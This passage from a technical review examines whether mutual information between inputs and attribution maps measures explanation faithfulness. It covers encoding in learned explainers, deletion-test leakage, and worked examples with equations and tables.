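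Chen and colleagues started with an image of pure noise and restored the original pixel values in order of attribution until the classifier regained a set level of confidence. Their method needed less than 3 per cent of the values, while the other methods needed at least 13 per cent. This is impressive compression, but the test closely resembles the method's own objective, which is to preserve a prediction with as little of the image as possible.

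A network can also keep its prediction for the wrong reasons. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* tested whether an optimizer that searches for attributions could make a network predict a chosen class from an all-black image, which contains no evidence for any class. The unconstrained optimizer succeeded 97.1 per cent of the time on ResNet50, while a constrained version succeeded 0.1 per cent of the time. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) compared nine ways of filling in deleted pixels when computing deletion scores, and found that the ranking of attribution methods depended too much on this choice to be reliable.

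Other researchers build the bottleneck into the model during training. *Interpretability with full complexity by constraining feature information* (2022) penalizes a model for the information it uses about each input feature. Varying the penalty gives a series of models, from ones that use very little information to ones that use more and make fewer errors. *From independent patches to coordinated attention* (2026) limits the information that passes between parts of an image inside a vision transformer. Both methods restrict the model's own computation, so there is less to explain, but the result describes the restricted model, not one trained without the limit.

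The effect on ordinary attribution maps can be small. *Spatial Information Bottleneck for Interpretable Visual Recognition* (2025) reports how well maps matched the outlines of birds before and after applying its training method. Pixel accuracy rose from 65.40 to 65.87 per cent for Grad-CAM and stayed at 78.28 per cent for Integrated Gradients.

### What a map has to keep and what it can leave out

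The best argument for more information concerns individual decisions. Suppose a lender's model refuses applicants for one of four equally common reasons, and each application determines which reason applies. By the data-processing inequality, an explanation that always reveals the right reason must carry at least 2 bits about the application. With less, some applicants can't find out why the model refused them. The minimum is 0 bits for the linear model, because its gradient is the same for every input.

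The best argument for less information is that an explanation has to separate what mattered from what didn't. If a lender refused someone because their income was below a threshold, stating the income to the nearest dollar adds many bits of information about the input without further explaining the refusal.

Leaving out detail can also reveal what different cases have in common. Bang and colleagues applied VIBI to a model that predicts whether an immune cell's receptor, a chain of amino acids, will bind to a particular target. The model found 79 per cent of the true bindings in the database it had learned from, but only 40 per cent in another database. They then looked for receptors in the second database whose explanations matched one from the first, highlighting the same amino acids in the same positions for the same target. The model's predictions were significantly better for these receptors.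 If the explanations had listed every amino acid, almost no two would have matched, and matching could not have shown which predictions to trust.

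## Is information about the model's output a better measure of faithfulness?

The bottleneck methods reward an explanation for information about the model's output and penalize it for information about the input. A simpler score drops the penalty and uses only I(Z;Ŷ), the mutual information between the explanation and the output. DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, lists this measure in its online catalogue of metrics, credits it to Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez, and treats it as a test of both correctness and completeness. DFKI argues that because mutual information is symmetric, a high value means the explanation both reflects the model's reasoning and covers it.

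But symmetry only means that we learn as much about the output from the explanation as we learn about the explanation from the output. A copy of the input gets the maximum score, since anyone with the input and the model can compute the output. A note that just states the output gets the same score. This measure, like the bottleneck objective, is therefore only useful if something restricts the form of the explanation. It also shares two weaknesses with I(X;Z). It doesn't change when a map's scores are reversed, and it is zero for the exact gradient of a linear model.

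### Learning to Explain

*Learning to Explain* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) restricts the explanation to k features of the input. Its method, L2X, looks for the selection rule that maximizes I(X_S;Ŷ), where S is the set of selected features and X_S holds their values. Bang and colleagues later added a penalty on information about the input. As in VIBI, a selector network scores the features and draws k of them at random, favouring those with high scores, and a predictor network estimates the output from the drawn features alone. To explain a new input, L2X runs the selector once and keeps the k features with the highest scores.

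The two networks train together to raise the average log probability that the predictor gives to the model's actual output. This raises a lower bound on the information:

I(X_S;Ŷ) ≥ H(Ŷ) + E[log q(Ŷ|X_S)]

where q is the predictor's estimate. This is the Barber–Agakov bound with the output in place of the input. Here the entropy term causes no trouble, because a classifier has few possible outputs and their frequencies are easy to count.

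The random draw is harder to handle, because a feature is either in or out and an all-or-nothing choice has no useful gradient. Chen and colleagues replace each draw with a set of weights:

Cᵢ = exp((log pᵢ + Gᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((log pⱼ + Gⱼ)/τ)

where pᵢ is the probability of drawing feature i, Gᵢ is random noise from a Gumbel distribution and τ is a constant, set to 0.1. With τ this small, one weight is usually close to 1 and the others close to 0. The method does this k times and gives each feature its largest weight.

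The results were good for 2018. Chen and colleagues explained a network that classified film reviews with 90 per cent accuracy. When they kept ten words of each review, blanked the rest and reran the same network, its prediction stayed the same for over 90 per cent of reviews. Crowd workers who saw only the ten words agreed with the network 84.4 per cent of the time, compared with 83.3 per cent for people who had read whole reviews. For a network that distinguished handwritten 3s from 8s, keeping four of the 49 patches in an image preserved 95.8 per cent of predictions.

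The original network wasn't trained on the selector's choices, so it couldn't have learned to extract information from which words were left. L2X trains its predictor alongside the selector, so that predictor can learn to do this.

### How a selection can encode the prediction

Suppose a classifier outputs "cat" and "dog" equally often, and two corner pixels have the same shade of grey in every photograph. A selector marks the top-left pixel when the classifier's output is "cat" and the bottom-right pixel when it is "dog". The information in this explanation has two parts, one from the choice of pixel and one from the pixel's value:

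I(S,X_S;Ŷ) = I(S;Ŷ) + I(X_S;Ŷ|S) = 1 + 0 = 1 bit

That is all the information there is about the output, so no explanation can score higher. Yet the prediction depended on neither pixel. This is encoding, in which the explanation conveys the answer through its form rather than the evidence it shows.

A selection can convey more than enough information for such a code. Choosing one pixel from a 28 by 28 image can convey up to 9.6 bits, while identifying one of ten digits takes 3.3. Choosing ten words from a 400-word review can convey about 64 bits, while identifying the review as positive or negative takes one.

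Chen and colleagues' proof for their optimal selector does not account for this, because it treats the probability of the output given the selected values as fixed, whatever rule selected them. In the example, the probability of "cat" is 50 per cent given only a grey corner pixel, but knowing that the selector chose that pixel determines the output.

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, prove that training the two networks together can favour such codes. Their lemma assumes that the input determines the class, that there are no more classes than features, and that the objective penalises each selected feature. The best solution then selects at most one feature per input, because one is enough to identify the class. L2X fixes the number of selected features, k, in advance instead of penalising each one, but it behaved the same way in their experiments.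 With k = 1, it classified handwritten digits with 96.0 per cent accuracy from a single pixel. By Fano's inequality, the pixel and its position must carry at least 2.95 of the 3.32 bits needed to identify the digit.

### Evaluators that cannot learn the code

Jethani and colleagues' test for encoding, EVAL-X, uses a separate evaluator. While training it, they hide each feature with probability ½, regardless of the image, so the pattern of hidden features carries no information about the class and the evaluator can learn only from the values that remain. They also built a new explanation method, REAL-X, which trains its selector against a predictor trained the same way. Their control, BASE-X, uses REAL-X's optimization procedure but trains the predictor jointly with the selector. INVASE, an earlier method, also trains both networks together, as L2X does. The table gives accuracy on handwritten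 digits.

| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

Without the code, L2X's pixel predicts the label little better than guessing. On chest X-rays, where the task was to detect an enlarged heart, L2X's accuracy fell from 75.0 to 54.0 per cent. Guessing would score about 50 per cent, since each class had about half the images. Two radiologists ranked the four methods' selections on 50 X-rays and put REAL-X first almost every time, with an average rank of 1.08. They judged whether the marked regions were enough for a diagnosis, which is a test of plausibility. The accuracies in the table are also measured against the true labels. To test faithfulness to a particular model, the evaluator would have to be trained on that model's outputs instead, which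 the method allows.

An explanation can easily score well under EVAL-X while using nothing from the model except its prediction. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes explanations of film reviews made by looking up the model's prediction and picking the words most typical of that label. With ten words per review, accuracy under EVAL-X reached 83.7 per cent, above the cutoff below which encoding is suspected. The score correctly reflects that these words are evidence about the label, but the procedure would have picked the same words for any other model that made the same prediction.

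### Penalizing encoding

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, turn the idea into a formal condition. Let v be a set of features and a their values. An explanation encodes if, for some selections that actually occur,

Pr(y | x_v = a, the explanation selected v) ≠ Pr(y | x_v = a)

Knowing that the method chose these features gives you information about the output beyond what their values provide. The grey pixel is an extreme case, with probabilities of 1 and 0.5.

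A subtler case involves what they call a control flow input, a feature that determines which other features matter. In one of their examples, a, b and c are fair coin flips. If c is 1, the output equals a with 90 per cent probability, and if c is 0, it equals b with the same probability. An explanation that shows a when c is 1 and b when c is 0 always includes the right evidence, but it omits c, which determines whether a or b matters.

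EVAL-X scores an explanation by the average log probability of the output given the selected values alone. Adding the entropy of the output, 1 bit here, gives uninformative explanations a score of zero. The middle columns of the table compare this score with the full information in the explanation, including what the choice of features reveals.

| Explanation | Encodes? | Full information (bits) | EVAL-X score (bits) | Score after penalty (bits) |
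|---|---|---|---|---|
| c, with a or b as c dictates | No | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Only a or b, as c dictates | Yes | 0.53 | 0.36 | −2.57 |
| Always a | No | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Always c | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Unlike full information, EVAL-X can distinguish the first two explanations. Puli and colleagues prove that the explanation with the best possible EVAL-X score never encodes. But if the explanation can show only one feature, the best remaining choice in this example is the one that hides c.

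Their remedy, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α · E[I(E_v;Ŷ | x_v = a)]

where E_v records whether the method selected v. The penalty is zero exactly when there is no encoding. In the example it is 0.147 bits before weighting, and the last column uses α = 20, the value in their experiments. Any α above about 2.5 would put the encoding explanation last.

They built the same structure from photographs. Each image had two coloured patches and two animal pictures, and the colour determined which animal counted. EVAL-X gave a higher score to showing the right animal without the colour (−0.41 nats) than to always showing the same animal patch (−0.61). STRIPE-X reversed this order, with scores of −0.87 and −0.61. When limited to one patch, REAL-X, which Jethani and colleagues designed to prevent encoding, produced another kind of encoding by leaving out the colour on every image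 in the dataset.

Puli and colleagues also asked Llama 3, a language model from Meta, to judge short film reviews and list the words it based its judgement on. Each review used one adjective for the writer's day and another for the film, and some ended with an instruction to swap the two. On more than 70 per cent of the data, the model listed the correct adjective but left out the sentence that determined which one was correct, even though the prompt told it to include every word it relied on. The explanations scored −2.78 on STRIPE-X, far below the −0.69 that an explanation with no information would get.

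The penalty has its own drawbacks. It ranks "always c", which by itself gives no information about the output, above an explanation that always shows the right evidence but not why it is the right evidence. Many users would prefer the second. An explanation that shows the same irrelevant feature for every input also never encodes, so an explanation can pass this test without being faithful. The scores also depend on several trained networks, and with α = 20 a small error in estimating the penalty can greatly lower the score of an explanation that doesn't encode.

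Puli and colleagues write that faithfulness has no formal definition. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that it is well defined, at least for explanations of the causal mechanisms inside a network. Information about the output doesn't identify those mechanisms, because two networks can compute the same output in different ways.

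### The same leak in deletion tests

Some deletion tests train a new network after removing the top-ranked pixels, as Zhang and colleagues did to test InputIBA. The best-known version is ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", in which a larger fall in accuracy indicates a better explanation. But *Don't be fooled* (2023) notes that the new network can learn the class from the positions of the removed pixels.

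Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, separate the two sources of information. Let C be the class, M the mask of removed positions, and X′ the image after removal and filling in. Expanding the information that X′ and M jointly carry about C in two different orders gives

I(X′;C) = I(X′;C|M) + I(M;C) − I(M;C|X′)

The left side determines how accurate the new network can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which the test is meant to measure. The second is the information in the shape of the mask. The third cancels some or all of the second if the filled-in image hides where the mask was.

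Suppose an object is equally likely to be on the left or the right of a plain background, and the class is the side it is on. A good map marks the object, and the test paints those pixels in a colour found nowhere else. No evidence remains, but the painted area is on the object's side, so the information is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 bit. The new network is always right, so the good map gets the worst possible result. If the paint matched the background perfectly, the sum would be 0 + 1 − 1 = 0, as it should be.

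The leak is large in practice. Rong and colleagues trained a network to sort CIFAR-10 images into their ten classes from masks alone, without pixel values. With masks from Integrated Gradients smoothed by SmoothGrad, it reached almost 80 per cent accuracy, compared with 85 per cent for a network trained on the full images.

They fix this by making the filled-in pixels harder to detect. They replace each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with weights of 1/6 for the four directly adjacent pixels and 1/12 for the four diagonal ones. When neighbours are also missing, they solve the equations for all the missing pixels together. They also add a little noise so that a network can't recognize the averages.

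The new filling changed the rankings of attribution methods considerably. With a fixed fill colour, smoothed Integrated Gradients ranked last of four related methods when the test removed the most important pixels first, but top when it removed the least important first. With the new filling, it ranked top in both orders. Across eight methods, the rank correlation between the two removal orders rose from −0.01 to 0.61 with retraining, and from 0.01 to 0.58 without. Results with and without retraining also agreed more closely, with correlations for the two orders rising from 0.15 and 0.09 to 0.84 and 0.94. Rong and colleagues therefore recommend skipping the retraining, which cuts computing time by about 99 per cent.

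Agreement between the two tests is good evidence that the leak no longer affects them, but both could still be wrong in the same way. Averaging neighbours restores scattered pixels much better than it restores a large solid region. A map that correctly picks out scattered pixels could therefore look unfaithful in either order, because the test removes hardly any information.

Better filling also can't help when the explanation leaves out a control flow input. In the example with three coin flips, deleting a when c is 1 and b when c is 0 leaves nothing that predicts the output. Puli and colleagues show that ROAR gives this explanation its best possible score, although it omits c. So the test can score a good map poorly because of the mask's shape, and can score a map well even though it omits an input the output depends on.

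### Information from a classifier's internal features

Kori, Glocker and Toni (2022), in *GLANCE*, move the comparison inside the model. They consider an explanation faithful if it depends more on the classifier than on the data, and they score it by its information about the classifier's internal features, F:

faithfulness index = I(F;Z) / √(H(F) · H(Z))

For discrete variables, the index runs from 0 to 1. Its average over 1,000 explanations was 0.22 for both LIME and Grad-CAM, 0.67 for DeepSHAP (a fast approximation to Shapley values), 0.92 for DeepLIFT and 0.97 for GLANCE, the paper's own method. GLANCE had an advantage because F is a compressed copy of the classifier's features that GLANCE produces and then explains.

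The index would give a low score to an explanation that is random or otherwise unrelated to what the classifier represents. It also penalizes detail that the classifier has discarded. Suppose the input is two coin flips and the classifier's features keep only the first. A map that shows just the first flip scores 1, while a map that shows both scores 1/√2, or about 0.71. Plain I(Z;Ŷ) would not penalize the extra flip.

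But a feature can be present inside a classifier without affecting its output. Suppose the internal features keep both flips, but the final layer uses only the first. A map of the first flip and a map of the second then both score 0.71, though only the first map shows what the prediction depended on. Reversing a map's scores also leaves the index unchanged.

The index can reach its maximum even for a map that ignores the classifier. If N images are equally likely, and each has distinct internal features and a distinct edge map from an ordinary edge detector, then the mutual information and both entropies are log N, so the edge map scores 1. So does every noiseless attribution method that gives each image a different map. As with I(X;Z), any differences between such methods' scores must come from how the quantities are estimated. For continuous features, the index may be undefined because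 one of the entropies can be negative.

Kori and colleagues define information flow as a measure of how the explanation changes when someone intervenes to set the internal features to new values. This definition would rule out the edge map, which has zero flow because changing a classifier's features doesn't affect an edge detector. But in deriving the index, they replace the intervention with ordinary observation. That step is valid only if nothing else influences both the features and the explanation, and here the image influences both.

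## When does more information mean a more faithful explanation?

More information about the input reliably means a more accurate attribution map only when competing methods estimate the same correct attribution and one adds less random noise. Otherwise, the amount of information doesn't show whether a map describes what the model used.

### Splitting the information in a map

For a deterministic model, the information in a map splits into a part about the output and a remainder:

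I(X;Z) = I(Ŷ;Z) + I(X;Z|Ŷ)

To derive this, expand the information that the input and output jointly carry about the map in two different orders:

I(X,Ŷ;Z) = I(X;Z) + I(Ŷ;Z|X) = I(Ŷ;Z) + I(X;Z|Ŷ)

Since Ŷ = f(X), anyone who knows the input also knows the output. I(Ŷ;Z|X) is therefore 0, and the identity follows.

Two maps can carry the same amount of information about the input even when only one shows what the model used. Suppose the input is four independent fair bits, and the model outputs "bit 1 AND bit 2". The output is 1 a quarter of the time, so its entropy is 0.81 bits. A map that shows bits 1 and 2 carries 2 bits of information about the input, 0.81 of them about the output and 1.19 not. A map that shows bits 3 and 4 also carries 2 bits about the input, but none of them are about the output.

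The 1.19 bits in the first map are useful because they identify the reasons behind a label, which the label alone does not. Suppose the model approves a loan only if the applicant has enough income (bit 1) and a long enough credit history (bit 2). A refusal then has three equally likely causes: low income, a short history, or both. Identifying the cause takes log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits. Three-quarters of applicants are refused and an approval has only one possible cause, so the average across all applicants is 0.75 × 1.58 = 1.19 bits. A method that kept only information about the output would remove the reasons for refusals.

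A further split separates this evidence from irrelevant detail. Let U stand for the features the model uses, here bits 1 and 2. Since U determines the output,

I(X;Z|Ŷ) = I(U;Z|Ŷ) + I(X;Z|U)

The table applies both splits to five possible maps, with all values in bits.

| What the map shows | Total | About the output | More about bits 1 and 2 | About bits 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bits 1 and 2 | 2 | 0.81 | 1.19 | 0 |
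| Bits 1 and 3 | 2 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 1 |
| Bits 3 and 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| All four bits | 4 | 0.81 | 1.19 | 2 |
| Only the output | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0 | 0 |

The map that shows everything, including the two bits the model doesn't use, has the most information. The last column would reveal this, but calculating it requires knowing which features the model uses, which is what people want to learn from the explanation.

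*A Dual-Perspective Approach to Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) defines two measures that do distinguish these maps. Soundness is the share of a map's total attribution that falls on features the model uses. Completeness is the share of the model's predictive information that the marked features contain. If each map divides its attribution equally among the bits it marks, the map of bits 1 and 2 scores 1 on both measures, the map of bits 1 and 3 scores ½ on both, and the map of all four bits scores ½ for soundness and 1 for completeness. For real networks, Li and colleagues have to infer the predictive features from how accuracy changes as they reveal more of the input.

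A map can carry information about the output even if it shows a bit the model doesn't use. If bit 3 were always a copy of bit 1, a map of bit 3 would carry 0.31 bits about the output, although changing bit 3 alone would never change the output. Conversely, if the model output 1 exactly when bits 1 and 2 differed, a map of bit 1 would carry no information about the output, although flipping bit 1 would always change it. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, make the same distinction between information and use for probes, small classifiers that read a property from a network's internal activity. They cite studies in which probes recovered information with high accuracy even from randomized representations.

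The information that the map alone gives about the output is at most I(X;Z), the mutual information between the input and the map, because the remainder in the first split can't be negative. In the four-bit example, always guessing 0 is wrong 25 per cent of the time. If the map carries only 0.1 bits about the input, Fano's inequality implies that someone who sees only the map will still be wrong at least 19.5 per cent of the time.

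This limit applies to a reader who has only the map. Most people who receive an explanation also receive the prediction, so the limit seldom matters to them. The limit is also why the gradient of a linear model can describe the model exactly yet carry no information about any input.

### Changing the model and keeping the input fixed

I(X;Z) measures how the map varies across inputs for one model. A faithful map should also depend on the model, and testing this means comparing different models on the same input. If θ is a model drawn from some set, I(θ;Z|X) measures this dependence.

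Take two equally likely models on the same four bits. Model A outputs "bit 1 AND bit 2", and model B outputs "bit 3 AND bit 4". Every map shows two bits and labels their positions. Three attribution methods then carry 2 bits about the input for either model:

- One always shows bits 1 and 2. Its maps carry no information about which model produced them.
- One shows the two bits the model uses. Its maps carry 1 bit about the model.
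- One shows the two bits the model ignores. Its maps also carry 1 bit about the model.

A map that stays the same for both models must be wrong for at least one of them. But a map can change with the model and still be wrong every time. To be faithful, its changes have to match changes in the model's behaviour.

*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) turns this into a test. A Rashomon set is a group of models that perform about equally well. If two such models have different top features in their explanations, each model should be more sensitive to its own top feature than the other model is. At the input (1, 1, 1, 1), the method that shows the bits in use passes because flipping bit 1 changes only A's output and flipping bit 3 changes only B's, while the method that shows the ignored bits fails.

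The test matters because models with nearly equal accuracy can produce very different maps, and neither accuracy nor a high I(X;Z) would show which map belongs to which model.

The weight-randomization test also varies the model. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) reports this test separately from faithfulness. The paper uses 1,000 images for the insertion and deletion tests and 100 of those images for the randomization test.

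### When methods differ only in sampling noise

The best case for Róisín Luo and colleagues' proposal starts by accepting some exact attribution as faithful. This could be the exact Shapley value, or the average gradient over infinitely many samples. Real methods use a limited number of samples, so a score in the map is

Z = a(X) + ε

where a(X) is the exact score and ε is random noise with an average of zero that doesn't depend on the input. If exact scores vary across inputs with variance s², the noise has variance σ², and both are normally distributed, the information is the same as for a noisy copy of a pixel's brightness:

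I(X;Z) = ½ log₂(1 + s²/σ²)

The average squared error of the score is σ². Less noise therefore means both more information and a more accurate score. (The formula for the information in a Shapley value is the same one, written with the total variance s² + σ².) If one sample has as much noise as the exact scores have variance, the results for a larger number of samples are:

| Samples averaged | Information (bits) | Average squared error, as a share of s² |
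|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 15 | 2 | 1/15 |
| 63 | 3 | 1/63 |

If the noise is normal, the ordering holds for any distribution of the exact scores. The noisier map has the same distribution as the cleaner map with extra noise added, so the data-processing inequality applies.

The improvement also appears when faithfulness is measured by infidelity. If every score in the map has independent noise with variance σ², the expected infidelity equals the exact map's infidelity plus σ² times the average squared length of the changes made to the input. Averaging more samples reduces the second term but not the first, so the map can become only as faithful as the exact map.

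Several departures from this case break the link.

Adding a constant bias of 5 to every score leaves the information unchanged but adds 25 to the average squared error. Bias can even raise the information. With s² = σ² = 1, a method that returns −10·a(X) + ε carries 3.33 bits, compared with 0.5 for the unbiased method, even though it ranks the features in roughly the reverse order.

SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and pixel dropping converge to different maps as the number of samples grows, so one may have more information than another only because its exact map varies more between images. Sarpong and Commey point out that the map with the lowest infidelity solves a least-squares problem that depends on the chosen input changes. A map suited to tiny changes around the input can therefore differ from one suited to a wide neighbourhood, even if both are free of noise.

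When noise depends on the input, a method can carry more information and still have a larger error. Suppose the exact score is 1 when bit 1 is 1, and 0 otherwise. A method that reports the wrong value 10 per cent of the time carries 0.53 bits and has an average squared error of 0.1. Another method reports the exact score but adds 0.5 whenever bit 3, which the model ignores, is 1. Its map reveals both bits, so it carries 2 bits, but its error is 0.125. It also carries more information than the exact score, which has only 1 bit. Noise independent of the input cannot cause such an excess, so carrying more information than the exact map is a warning sign. This check is useless when the exact map's information is infinite, as it usually is for continuous scores.

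When noise is spread unevenly over the scores, a method can carry more information and still have a larger error. Suppose a map has two scores, each with s² = 1. One method has noise variances of 0.01 and 1, and another has 0.1 for both. The first carries 3.83 bits and the second 3.46, but the total squared error is 1.01 for the first and 0.2 for the second, because information depends on the logarithm of the noise and error doesn't. Here, the method with more information is guaranteed to have a smaller error only if it has less noise on every score.

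The comparison by Róisín Luo and colleagues is outside the favourable case. They ran every method for the same 100 "epochs", presumably rounds of sampling, so the differences in mutual information probably come more from the methods' different targets than from the amount of sampling. The favourable case would apply to comparing 10 samples with 50 for the same method, as long as the noise behaved as described. It may not for SmoothGrad, since gradients fluctuate more around some images than others.

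### Information about the correct attribution

Measuring information about the correct attribution avoids some of these problems. *The Query Channel* (Karakaya and Ercetin, 2026) does this for methods that explain a prediction by masking parts of the input, such as LIME and KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values. Both run the model on many randomly masked copies of an input and fit a linear model to the outputs.

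Karakaya and Ercetin compare this to sending a message over a noisy telephone line. The message is the correct attribution, Φ, and each model query delivers a little information about it. If Mₜ lists which features query t keeps, the model's response is

Rₜ = Mₜ·Φ + noise

The analysis concerns I(Φ;R|M), the information that the responses provide about the correct attribution once the masks are known. It doesn't involve I(X;Z), because the input stays fixed.

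Suppose that exactly k of the d features matter and that every set of k is equally likely. Identifying the right set S takes

H(S) = log₂(d choose k) bits

For T queries, the required rate is H(S)/T bits per query. The capacity C is the most information about Φ that one query can provide on average, however the masks are chosen. By the main theorem, if H(S)/T > C, the probability of identifying the wrong set is at least 1 − e^(−AT) for some positive constant A, whatever procedure turns the responses into an explanation.

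The theorem helps explain why short explanations need fewer queries. Naming the 10 features that matter out of 10,000 takes about 111 bits. Giving all 10,000 scores to a precision of one part in 16 takes 40,000 bits, so at the same capacity the full list of scores needs about 360 times as many queries.

The proof's main step is to bound the information that T queries provide about Φ by T·C bits. The published version allows the masks to depend on the correct answer, but drops a term that could then be positive. For LIME and KernelSHAP, which choose their masks without knowing the answer, this term is zero, so dropping it doesn't affect the result. Fano's inequality is enough to show that too few queries must cause errors, but it gives a weaker result than the exponential one.

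Karakaya and Ercetin also state the converse, that at any rate below capacity, the best possible decoder almost always succeeds if there are enough queries. They only outline a proof, and the claim is false for their definition of capacity, which counts information about the sizes of the scores as well as about which features matter. In their main simulation, 2 of 12 features matter, the scores of those two are standard normal, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. A query that masks nothing provides 3.83 bits about Φ, which equals the capacity. But this information is only about the sum of the two scores and doesn't help identify the two features.

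Two queries can't identify the pair, even though by this capacity they could provide 7.66 bits, more than the 6.04 needed. Each query either keeps or masks a feature, so there are only four possible histories for 12 features, and no decoder can distinguish features that share a history. The theorem also fails with more queries, because if two features matter and the rate is 3 bits per query, there are always more features than possible histories. Capacity therefore sets a minimum number of queries but doesn't show that this number is sufficient.

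In the simulation, Karakaya and Ercetin compared three decoders on the same queries. The best one tried all 66 possible pairs of features, and its success rate rose sharply near the point where the estimated information about Φ reached 6.04 bits. Lasso, a regression that favours few non-zero scores and stands in for LIME, needed more queries. Ordinary least squares, which stands in for KernelSHAP, needed the most, as expected, since it needs at least 12 queries to determine 12 scores uniquely. When there are enough queries for the best decoder but not for the other two, the responses contain enough information for a correct explanation, but the usual methods fail to extract it. More information, even about the correct attribution, therefore doesn't guarantee a better map, because the result also depends on the decoder.

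Another experiment varied the resolution of the explanation by dividing the image into different numbers of segments. The model summed the brightness of the pixels in a rectangle around an astronaut's face and added noise. With 300 queries, the recovered map matched the rectangle well when the image had far fewer than 150 segments, but the match collapsed as the number approached 300. Karakaya and Ercetin interpret such failures as a limit that no decoder could overcome. This interpretation assumes that every set of segments is equally likely. A 100 by 100 grid contains only about 25.5 million rectangles, so a decoder restricted to rectangles would need just 24.6 bits to identify the right one.

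The analysis also assumes that a correct linear explanation exists. The product model at (3, 2) returns 6 when both features are present and 0 otherwise, and no linear function of the mask gives those responses. Karakaya and Ercetin treat such mismatches as extra random noise. When they added interactions between features to a noiseless simulation, Lasso and ridge regression kept making errors even when the interactions were fairly weak. For a real network with strong interactions, someone first has to decide which attribution is correct. That decision depends on what faithfulness means, which can't be derived from information theory.

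### Faithfulness tests that disagree

Any claim that more information makes an explanation more faithful has to specify a faithfulness test, because different tests can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Shanklin and colleagues prove this with a model of four features. The model's score is 20 when all four are present, and removing them one at a time lowers it by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They compare three maps, measuring sufficiency and comprehensiveness with the two top-ranked features.

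| Map | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each map is best on a different test. The top map perfectly predicts the effect of removing any single feature, but keeping only its top two features leaves a score of just 1. If three methods produced these maps, ranking the methods by mutual information could agree with at most one test on this input.

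The tests disagree because each is based on a different interpretation of what the map shows about the model. In Shanklin and colleagues' framework, though, any measure of faithfulness to a fixed model has to compare the explanation with the model's score on at least one input. Mutual information between inputs and maps doesn't make that comparison, so it would not qualify.

Their credit example shows how the choice affects applicants. Suppose a short credit history and high use of available credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley calculation splits the joint effect into 2 and 2, so a notice limited to two reasons would list late payments and inquiries. These are the factors with the largest shares of responsibility, but the notice misleads the applicant about what to correct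 first, because correcting either of the interacting factors would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed factor. The notice also gives the applicant no reason to check the record of credit use, even if that record is wrong.

Tests also disagree on real models. *EvalAttAI* (2023) observes that methods for making image maps can do well on insertion and badly on deletion, or the reverse. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) altered 116 internal features of a language model and compared the effects with attribution scores. With a linear model, SHAP and Integrated Gradients scores had a correlation with the effects of 0.256 on the measure of importance, but −0.054 on direction, which was not distinguishable from zero. The weights of a simple probe reached 0.410 on direction.

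How well a method scores can also depend on the dataset. Li and colleagues added small square watermarks to photographs to reveal their class, and designed a dummy method that used knowledge of the watermarks' shape. It ranked first in a deletion test on those images and last on the original ones. They also note that tests based only on rank can't distinguish the scores (1, 2, 3) from (1, 1.1, 100), although the second set gives the third feature much more importance.

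Madsen and colleagues propose two conditions for faithfulness. An explanation's scores must predict, within a stated tolerance, the effects of changes to the model's input or internal variables, and the changes must be of a kind that appeared in training. They trained a language model to fill in masked words, so that masking a word to test an explanation doesn't create an input unlike the training data. This removes one source of disagreement between tests, but researchers still have to choose which words to mask together and how to combine the results.

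### Evidence that links the two

No published study, including the one by Róisín Luo and colleagues, seems to have tested whether the mutual information between inputs and maps correlates with a faithfulness score across a set of methods.

The closest evidence concerns how much of the input remains during a test, which is a different kind of information. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) examines language model tests that keep each input word with a probability equal to its attribution score. A method that gives higher scores on average keeps more words, so the model's output may stay closer to the original even if the method is no better at identifying the important words.

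For example, suppose one map gives four words scores of 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4, and another gives the squares of those scores. The first keeps 2 words on average and the second 1.12, so the test may favour the first. But squaring is reversible for positive scores, so both methods have the same mutual information with the input. Huang and Chan correct for this by raising each map's scores to whatever power makes the expected number of retained words equal, which makes the two maps in this example identical. With this correction, their attribution method did well on the test that removes important words, but no method was consistently best on the test that keeps them.

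Results from separate studies give one hint that mutual information and faithfulness rise together. Róisín Luo and colleagues found that SmoothGrad had more mutual information with the input than Integrated Gradients on both ResNet-18 and ResNet-50. SmoothGrad also did better than Integrated Gradients in Martino and Tschiatschek's insertion and deletion tests on ResNet-18, and in Schulz and colleagues' degradation test on ResNet-50. But with only one pair of methods, the agreement could easily be a coincidence. The studies also used different images, and may have used different versions of SmoothGrad, since Luo and colleagues average absolute gradients.

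A direct test would take little extra work, because Luo and colleagues already measured how mutual information changes with the pixel-dropping probability. Running deletion, insertion and infidelity tests on the same maps would show whether any of those scores is best at the dropping probability where mutual information peaks.
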